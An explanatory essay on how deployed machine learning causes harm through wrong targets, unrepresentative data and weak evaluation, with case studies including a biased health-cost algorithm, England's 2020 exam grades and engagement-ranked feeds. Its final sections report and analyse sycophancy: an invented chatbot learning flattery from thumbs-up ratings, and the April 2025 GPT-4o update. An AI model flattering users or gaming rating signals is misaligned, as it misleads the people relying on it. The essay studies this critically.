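# When deployed machine learning causes harm: specification failures, case studies and the duties of practitioners

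## What is a specification, and where can it go wrong?

A machine learning system is a computer program that works from patterns in past data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders use such systems to judge loan applications, employers to sort CVs, and hospitals to pick out patients for tests or extra care. Some of these systems have harmed the people whose cases they handled. Often the program did what its builders had set it up to do, but that was wrong for the people affected.

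A specification is the statement, in words, data and code, of what a system should do. In ordinary software the team writes most of it down before programming starts, but in machine learning a large part of it is in the data. The team supplies past cases with their outcomes, and training adjusts the model until its predictions are close to those outcomes. The system's job is then to predict whatever the outcomes measure, so the specification can be wrong even if everything the team wrote down is correct.

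### From a wish to a working system

Suppose a hospital group wants to "find patients who need help" for a programme in which nurses phone people at home, check their medicines and book their appointments. The group has far more patients than places, and its records don't directly show who needs help. The team therefore has to choose a target, the quantity that the model will predict, from the data it has. It could use next year's costs (the choice behind a health care algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients), the number of chronic illnesses, or emergency admissions over the next twelve months. If it picks emergency admissions, each past patient has a label, the recorded value of the target, which is either "admitted" or "not admitted". Admission is then a proxy for need, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

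Proxies are more accurate for some people than for others. Of two equally sick patients, one may live beside the hospital and be admitted, while the other lives two hours away and stays home, so only the first has an admission on record. When the gap between the label and what it stands for differs between groups, the data have label bias.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a further mismatch, which better records would not fix. Decision makers usually want to know about a situation that did not happen. The nurses, for example, want to know who would get worse without their calls, but the records show what happened under whatever care each patient received. A patient whom a diligent family doctor kept out of hospital therefore counts as low risk. Tal calls this target specification bias and argues that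 it leads people to overestimate how accurate their predictions are.

In practice, teams rarely choose a target once and for all. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, watched one target change during six months of fieldwork with the data science team of a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary collected details from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the data could not support that target. The team did have credit scores for about a tenth of the leads, and people in the business believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. Through what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies, "quality" came to mean "a credit score over 500". The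 models did little better than chance for people near that threshold, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure as a problem of telling one kind of bad credit from another, and the question of what makes a lead good was no longer part of the discussion.

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They started from the data they had, tried a target, and replaced or reworked it if it was hard to predict or maintain. They were willing to compromise on validity (whether the target measures the thing they care about) if the stakes seemed low or the alternatives expensive. Several would not compromise on predictive performance, and one had a fixed score that a model must reach before a project could go ahead. Guerdan and colleagues attribute this to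 the fact that performance, unlike validity, comes as a single number. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own professional networks, so the study cannot establish how common this habit is. But it is a plausible way for a poor target to survive, since a team may drop targets that are hard to predict and keep one that is easy to predict but measures the wrong thing.

After choosing a target, the hospital team assembles its data. Representative data have the same mix of people and conditions that the system will meet in use; records from the group's city hospital may not represent patients at its rural clinics. Even good data become outdated as drugs, admission rules and diseases change. Practitioners call any difference between the training data and the data in use distribution shift. The team trains the model on some of the records and tests it on the rest. External validation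 is a harder test that uses data from people or places not involved in building the model. Someone then sets a threshold, the score above which a nurse makes a phone call, and daily use begins.

The developer is the organisation that builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on real people, and may have bought the model without seeing any of the choices above. A practitioner is anyone whose job includes building, testing, buying or running such a system.

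### What people want, what they build, what it does

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog with a post that sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, 2018). They distinguished three levels of specification, which Rudner and Toner explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) using the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

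The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, for instance a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is what the robot does when it runs. In the hospital's case, the ideal specification is a list of the patients the nurses could help most, the design specification is a prediction of emergency admissions, and the revealed specification is the list that appears on the nurses' screens.

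Rudner and Toner illustrate the gap between ideal and design specifications with a tool that Amazon developed to rate CVs. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but it trained the tool on data from people it had already hired. The tool therefore gave high ratings to CVs that resembled theirs and lower ratings to CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers noticed after several months, but it is unclear how far recruiters relied on the tool.

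Sometimes a flaw in the design becomes visible only in the revealed behaviour. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had built a program to score school essays from one to six and had adopted the field's most prominent measure of success. The model that did best on that measure never gave a six, although nobody had specified that it should withhold the top mark. Some students would not accept a lower score and submitted thirty, forty or even sixty attempts at the same essay.

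The scheme's weak point is the ideal specification. It assumes that designers know what they want, but the car-finance team worked that out as it went along. It also takes the designer's wishes as the standard, although what matters for patients and job applicants is whether anyone considered their wishes at all. Rudner and Toner grant that a system can match its designer's intentions and still do harm, because the designer may be malicious or indifferent.

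### Where harm enters

The three levels can be used to locate a gap, but not to identify which step of the work caused it. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) go through the process step by step and name seven places where harm can enter. They call all seven "bias", mostly because others already had.

| Source of harm | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
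| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is one that people do not want to reproduce | A language model picks up from news text that nurses are women and engineers are men |
| Representation bias | The data contain too few examples of some of the people or things the system will meet | A photo collection with 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China |
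| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse proxy for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that need different treatment | A general model of Twitter posts takes a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
| Learning bias | A technical choice in training widens gaps in performance | Developers shrink a model, and it loses accuracy mainly on rare cases |
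| Evaluation bias | The test data do not match the people the system is for | A face benchmark with few dark-skinned women hides errors on them |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

The reason to keep these apart is that they call for different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher who trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks. It misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it has seen too few of them, adds more records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and its performance on women improves. A colleague is building a model to pick new lab technicians from their CVs, with scores from human raters as labels. His model seldom rates women as suitable. He too collects many more examples of women, and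 nothing changes. (In Suresh and Guttag's earlier *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), the researcher is an engineer with a smile detector, and the story ends the same way.)

Let Y be the quality that matters, such as being a good technician, and Y′ the rater's score, which is recorded in its place. A function t turns Y into Y′, and a function s determines whose records enter the data. Collecting more CVs from women changes s, but the fault is in t, because the same raters score the new CVs with the same prejudices.

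The example is simplified. Suresh and Guttag themselves point out that a diagnosis is only a proxy for a disease, and that doctors misdiagnose some groups more than others. If doctors at the researcher's hospital missed heart attacks in women, those patients are labelled "no heart attack" in her data. Adding records of the women whom doctors did diagnose would improve her figures without correcting those labels.

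When the same process produced the labels for training and for testing, Passi and Barocas write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes." Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from their work with hospitals and insurers. Simple checks can show that a group is missing from the data or that predictions for it are inaccurate, but to find out whether the model is predicting the wrong thing, a person has to write down the ideal target and compare the model against it.

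### What a test does measure

Suppose the labels are sound and 100 of 1,000 hypothetical people have a disease. The base rate, the share of a population with the condition, is then 10%. A model flags some of the 1,000 people.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 healthy people whom the model flagged are its false positives. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, here 80 of 170, or 47%. If a nurse calls everyone on the list, more than half the calls will go to people without the disease. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classed correctly, is 89%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 90%.

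If the same model is used where only 20 people in 1,000 are sick, and it still catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, it finds 16 cases and raises 98 false alarms. Positive predictive value falls from 47% to 14%, although the model has not changed. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states that predictive values vary with how common a disease is, while sensitivity in theory does not. The theory assumes that only the disease affects the result, so sensitivity can also fall in a new hospital with different patients and equipment. Teams can also calculate each figure separately by sex or ethnic group, but when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all of the figures across groups.

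All these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. If we pick one of the 100 sick people and one of the 900 healthy people at random, AUROC is the chance that the model gives the sick person the higher score. A model that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Developers like to quote AUROC because it sums up a model in one figure, and the interviewee with the fixed score used 0.7 as the pass mark. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) defend AUROC as a measure of ranking but argue that no value of it makes a model useful. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It scored 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave that score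 unchanged, but even women at extreme risk would then be advised against the more thorough operation. The model's effect on patients depends on the risk threshold above which surgeons choose that operation. At a threshold of 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each malignant tumour they treat that way. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

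### Accidents in the laboratory and on the road

A good test result describes a model, but a deployed system also includes the people around it. Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the field of AI safety has been slow to recognize this. They were responding to a much-cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. The 2016 paper sorted accidents by the step in the technical design where things went wrong. Raji and Dobbe looked for real deployments that matched three of its problems.

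"Safe exploration" means limiting the harm that a system does while it is still learning. Raji and Dobbe illustrate it with two fatal crashes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports focused on the software. Tesla's had failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, and Uber's had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on the safeguards. Uber's managers could review how test drivers behaved but rarely did, and the driver in Tempe was distracted by a phone. The Board cited an "inadequate safety culture" in that case. The Tesla driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too heavily, and its attention checks did not keep the driver engaged.

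Raji and Dobbe's example of "negative side effects" is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records and led to a class action. The harm came from a decision about how to build the system, and it fell on people who had no say in the objective. "Scalable oversight" concerns goals that are too vague or too expensive to check often. The example is IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Raji and Dobbe report that privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they used treatment guidelines and journal articles instead. Watson's advice was often too general for the clinic, and the project closed before any physician trusted it with a real patient.

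Both companies were trying out unfinished products on public roads, where failures of perception were to be expected. Whether someone died therefore depended on the safeguards, even if the technical fault came first and a car that had seen the truck would have braked. A more serious limitation is that Raji and Dobbe picked their cases to fit three definitions. The cases show that a purely technical account can miss the main cause of a disaster, but not how often this happens.

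### Three faults

Most of the documented failures result from a wrong target, unrepresentative data or an unexamined evaluation. A target is wrong when the label, or the score that training optimises, measures something other than what people needed. Data are unrepresentative when they omit or underrepresent some of the people the system will judge. An evaluation is unexamined when nobody has properly tested the system where and how it is used. These three causes correspond closely to Suresh and Guttag's measurement, representation and evaluation bias, respectively. Their deployment bias also belongs with evaluation, but their other categories are harder to place.

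The same division applies outside hospitals and to newer kinds of model. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, distinguishes a requirement gap, where the stated requirements differ from what people want; a model gap, where the assumed conditions differ from the real ones; and an evaluation gap, where the checks pass a program that breaks its stated requirements.

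Obermeyer and colleagues have found that wrong targets are far more common than unrepresentative data. This is the experience of one group of advisers, mostly in American health care, but it matters to anyone with a limited budget because the natural first response is to buy more data, which doesn't fix a wrong target.

One system can have all three faults, and one can hide another. The hospital group might predict admissions when it cares about need, train on city patients when it also serves rural ones, and test the model on held-out city records. The model would probably pass, because the test data would contain the same mistakes as the training data.

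## What happens when the system predicts the wrong quantity?

Many American hospitals and insurers run care programmes like the invented one above and use software to rank patients for places. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial product's results, but this team also had the algorithm's inputs, the target its developer had chosen, and records of how the patients fared afterwards.

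### Equal scores, unequal illness

The data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

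Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, but their average score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

A count of illnesses includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates the gap if Black patients get less care. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings depend less on diagnosis, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

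The researchers simulated how places in the programme would change without the gap. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That second figure shows how far apart the two groups were at the cutoff. It isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the simulation used illness counts from the year the algorithm was meant to predict and never moved a sick White patient up from below the cutoff. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, 26.7% of its top group was Black.

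### How an accurate prediction produced the gap

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, later spending per patient was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work and childcare, which can keep insured people from seeing a doctor, and to discrimination and mistrust. They could not say how much each cause contributed. In one trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

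A simple model shows how lower spending becomes a higher bar. Let H be a patient's illness, measured by what treatment would cost with full access to care, and let a be an access factor, the share of that care the patient gets. Spending is then

C = a × H

Suppose the algorithm predicts C perfectly and the hospital selects everyone whose predicted spending is at least k. A patient gets a place if a × H ≥ k, that is, if H ≥ k/a. A patient with full access (a = 1) needs an H of at least k. A patient with an access factor of 0.8 needs at least k/0.8, or 1.25k, and so has to be 25% sicker to get a place.

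Two hypothetical patients, Ann and Ruth, each need $2,500 of care a year for every chronic illness they have. The cutoff is $10,000. Ann gets all the care she needs, while Ruth gets 80% of the care she needs.

| Patient | Access factor | Chronic illnesses | Predicted spending | Actual spending | Place in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.0 | 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Ruth | 0.8 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |
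| Ruth, with one more illness | 0.8 | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

In the real data, a gap of 26.3% would correspond to an access factor of about 0.79, although access varies between patients.

Suppose an auditor tests the algorithm against actual spending. The error is zero for both Ann and Ruth, and it stays at zero if the auditor breaks the results down by race. Spending records contain only the product of a and H, and four illnesses with full access give the same product as five with an access factor of 0.8. An auditor who uses spending alone can't tell these cases apart. More data would only bring the predictions closer to a × H.

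A well-meant correction can make the harm worse. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original team had released. Their first model predicted spending without using race, and at the hospital's referral threshold White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. A team that trusted the cost label might see this as a flaw and add race to the inputs. When Mhasawade and colleagues did so, spending evened out but the gap in illness widened. In the example, a model without race partly averages the two access factors, and adding race can let it apply the full discount to Ruth.

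The same can happen with other inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models on the synthetic data to predict spending. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. They also proved that, under certain conditions, dropping an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, with the other inputs held fixed, its relationships with the true outcome and the proxy run in opposite directions.

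### Was cost a legitimate target?

Cost was a conventional quantity to predict. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost sums up a patient's needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, 2019).

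Cost is the right target for some purposes. An insurer budgeting for next year needs to know that Ruth will cost $8,000, however unjust the reason. But the hospital used the score to decide who would get extra care, and the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs.

Even a hospital that cared only about money would want to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, rather than total costs. Care programmes are also supposed to save money, and the patients who will cost most might offer the largest savings. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the evidence is that these programmes do not lower spending overall. They mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

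The researchers tested this by training three new models on two thirds of the data, without race as an input. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The researchers then looked at each model's top 3% of patients in the remaining third.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
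|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also reduced that group's share of total costs by about a quarter, which an insurer would notice. But the group's share of avoidable costs, which the nurses might be able to reduce, hardly changed. The model trained on avoidable costs captured more of those costs than the total-cost model did, and it selected one and a half times as many Black patients. For this programme, then, financial reasons do not justify using total cost as the label.

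None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Using any of them assumes that the patients with the greatest needs gain most, but some very sick people may gain little from a nurse's phone call. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias, and a better count of illnesses does not remove it.

Doctors had the final say for most patients, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

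After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They reran the model on existing records, so the result does not measure what happened to patients afterwards. The researchers continued working with the company, unpaid, to add the change to a later version.

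### England's exam grades in 2020

A wrong target can also do harm without a gap between racial groups. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Students still needed grades, especially those taking A levels, the exams on which most university offers depend. The exams regulator, Ofqual (2020), described its solution in the interim report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. The solution was a statistical model rather than machine learning, because exam boards calculated the grades by a fixed mathematical procedure instead of training a model on examples.

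Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked their students in each subject. Using these grades unchanged would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual also expected some schools to be more optimistic than others, which would have been unfair to students at the stricter ones. It therefore used a model that predicted the spread of grades at each school from that school's results in the same subject over the previous three years, and adjusted the prediction if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams.

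Suppose 10% of a school's maths students have usually got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and this year's twenty students have earlier results similar to those of previous students. The school gets two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds, which go to the students in order of rank. The student in third place gets a B even if she would have got an A in the exam, and the student in first place cannot get an A* however good he is. The students' own work in maths affects their grades only through their rank.

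Ofqual's process kept national results fairly steady. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points, far less than it would have under the teachers' grades. Ofqual's analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. But that kind of analysis compares group averages, so it could miss harm to the people most at risk, who were strong students at schools with weak past results.

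Ofqual tested the model on individual students, using exam results from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. This is a loose standard, because one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. The test was also easier than the real task, because Ofqual ranked the students in each school by their actual 2019 exam marks. In 2020 the ranking had to come from teachers, whose estimates in earlier research had correlated with real grades at between 0.76 and 0.85. The only drawback Ofqual listed for ranking by exam marks was that some students would be tied.

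Ofqual accepted that no statistical model was reliable for small classes and gave more weight to the teachers' grades there. Those grades were usually optimistic, so students in small classes tended to do better.

Ministers had asked for a grade distribution like that of other years, and a regulator has good reason to want one. As with the cost score, the problem was how the result was used, because universities and employers read a grade as a statement about one student. After public protests, the model lost most of its effect because students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

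### Testing a label before training

The easiest check can be done without a model. In their 2021 playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues advise teams that have written down an ideal target to work out who might lose out because the actual target differs from it. A clinic that wants to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment may have records of all missed appointments, including those of people who had no way to get there. A model for the onset of disease may learn from billing codes, which depend on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer (a sepsis model discussed later had this problem). A welfare model may learn from officials' subjective judgements, as in Amsterdam.

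A team that has an independent measure of the ideal target can plot it against the proxy for each group. In the hospital data, a graph of spending against the number of illnesses would have shown the gap before anyone trained an algorithm. One measure is seldom enough, because illness counts and even blood pressure readings exist only for people who come in for care. Sometimes a team has to build the measure itself. In the playbook's study of emergency triage at one medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers translated the list into diagnoses and test results. The existing triage score caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

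A team with several candidate labels can train a small model on each and compare the people selected, as in the experiment above. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker screen called AEquity, which trains a small network to compress and rebuild patient records and estimates how much data the network needs for each group. If it needs very different amounts for Black and White patients with the same label, the label may be picking out different kinds of patient. On a sample of 1,024 people from the synthetic hospital data, the two groups' estimates for high-risk patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but there was no significant difference when it was chronic illnesses. The answer was already known in this case, however, and a label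 that is equally wrong for both groups can still pass the screen.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test for a finished model before it is deployed. The team names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as a student's later grades, and one that the model must not be predicting, such as race. The model passes only if its error is reliably lower for every acceptable outcome than for the forbidden one. In an example using admissions data, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because a valid model can also fail. The hospital algorithm would probably have passed, and the gap between Black and White patients would have remained. Its average scores for the two groups were almost the same, so it would probably have predicted illness much better than race.

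Other researchers try to limit the damage when a team has to use a flawed label. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes giving the model inputs based on an explicit rubric, so that they contain less irrelevant detail through which the model could learn the label's bias. The paper also warns that methods which correct the training objective depend on strong assumptions about how the labels became biased, and these assumptions may be false.

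Checking a label against the truth requires a second measure that does not share the label's faults. Mhasawade and colleagues can identify a biased proxy only if they have at least one unbiased proxy, and they leave open what to do without one. Ofqual had no such measure for the students of 2020 because the exams that would have provided it were cancelled. Hospitals are usually better placed to get one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a subset of people when it is too expensive to record for everyone. Before training a model, a hospital could examine a few hundred patients, including some who rarely see a doctor, and compare their health with their spending.

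## What happens when users' clicks and ratings become the goal?

The developer of the hospital algorithm trained it to forecast patients' later costs accurately. Other systems are designed to increase a number. A video site, for example, estimates how long someone will watch and chooses the next video most likely to keep them watching.

The difference between predicting a number and training a system to raise it matters because the number is usually a proxy. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot and collects users' ratings as a sign of helpfulness. A model that only predicts the ratings doesn't change the chatbot's answers, so if better answers got higher ratings before, they still do. But if the company trains the chatbot to get higher ratings, the answers change, and some of the new ones may please people for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. Ratings then rise while helpfulness stays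 the same or falls.

### Goodhart's law

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, trace the problem back to central banks in the early 1970s. Several banks tried to control inflation by setting a target for a quantity that had a stable relationship with it, but in most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975, and Goodhart's law is now best known in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training a model consists of improving a measure, so Thomas and Uminsky expect the law to matter even more in machine learning than it did in banking.

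A small invented example shows how this can happen even when users value help more than flattery. People show a chatbot their plan to open a café, in which the rent is far too high, and ask what it thinks. Each answer has a helpfulness H and a flattery F, both from 0 to 10. The percentage of users who click thumbs-up is

T = 6H + 4F

| Answer | Helpfulness | Flattery | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
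| Offers general remarks about cafés | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| Points out that the rent is high | 5 | 1 | 34% |
| Works out what rent the café could afford | 8 | 1 | 52% |
| Calls the plan brilliant and mentions the rent in passing | 4 | 9 | 60% |

At first the chatbot gives only the first three answers, equally often. Average helpfulness is 5 and average approval is 34%. The three answers are equally flattering, so thumbs-up clicks rank them perfectly by helpfulness, and a team that studied these records would conclude that clicks are an excellent measure of it. The team then trains the chatbot to get as many thumbs-up clicks as possible, and the chatbot learns to give the fourth answer. Approval rises from 34% to 60%, and helpfulness falls from 5 to 4. The team could not have foreseen this from the old records, because they contained no very flattering answers.

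People can also game a target on purpose. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some hospitals responded by cancelling operations to free up staff, keeping patients queuing in ambulances, or putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey only 69% said they had been. A chatbot can learn to game ratings without intending to, because training makes highly rated answers more likely whatever the reason for the rating.

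### Social media feeds

Social media companies were training systems on users' reactions long before chatbots became popular. In 2012 Google said on a company blog that people watching more YouTube was a sign that they were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, later said that this focus on watch time had favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

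Thomas and Uminsky present YouTube as a clear case of harm from optimizing a metric, but later evidence is more mixed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that researchers found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Those viewers may simply have wanted the videos. To show that the ranking is at fault, researchers have to separate its effect from what users choose for themselves.

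Milli and colleagues tried to do this for Twitter (now X). Its main feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether the user would reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. Users could switch to a feed that showed the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement feed and hid them until the survey began. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

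The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. A positive number means the engagement feed scored higher.

| Participants' judgement | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
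| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. But users barely preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed, and they liked its political tweets less. The comparison largely controls for which accounts people follow, although over the years the engagement feed also influences which accounts they discover.

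The audit did not assign people to use different feeds, and it provides little evidence about lasting effects. A separate study of Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents up to three months later. Milli and colleagues' participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit does show that a feed can succeed by its own measure while its readers consider it barely better than a simple list.

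### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down.

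OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness five times since May 2024. For each update, it first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model answer many prompts and grades the answers with several reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The choice of signals and their weights determine how the finished model behaves.

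The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

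The café example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives 70 points to the answer that works out an affordable rent and 60 to the flattering one. Thumbs-up clicks give them 52 and 60. If w is the weight on clicks and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal, the total scores are

helpful answer: 70(1 − w) + 52w = 70 − 18w

flattering answer: 60(1 − w) + 60w = 60

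The flattering answer wins once w is above 10/18, or about 56%. If a team starts with w at 40% and separately tests two changes that each add ten percentage points, w is 50% in each test and the helpful answer still wins. If the team releases both changes together, w reaches 60% and the flattering answer wins.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but this is not proven.

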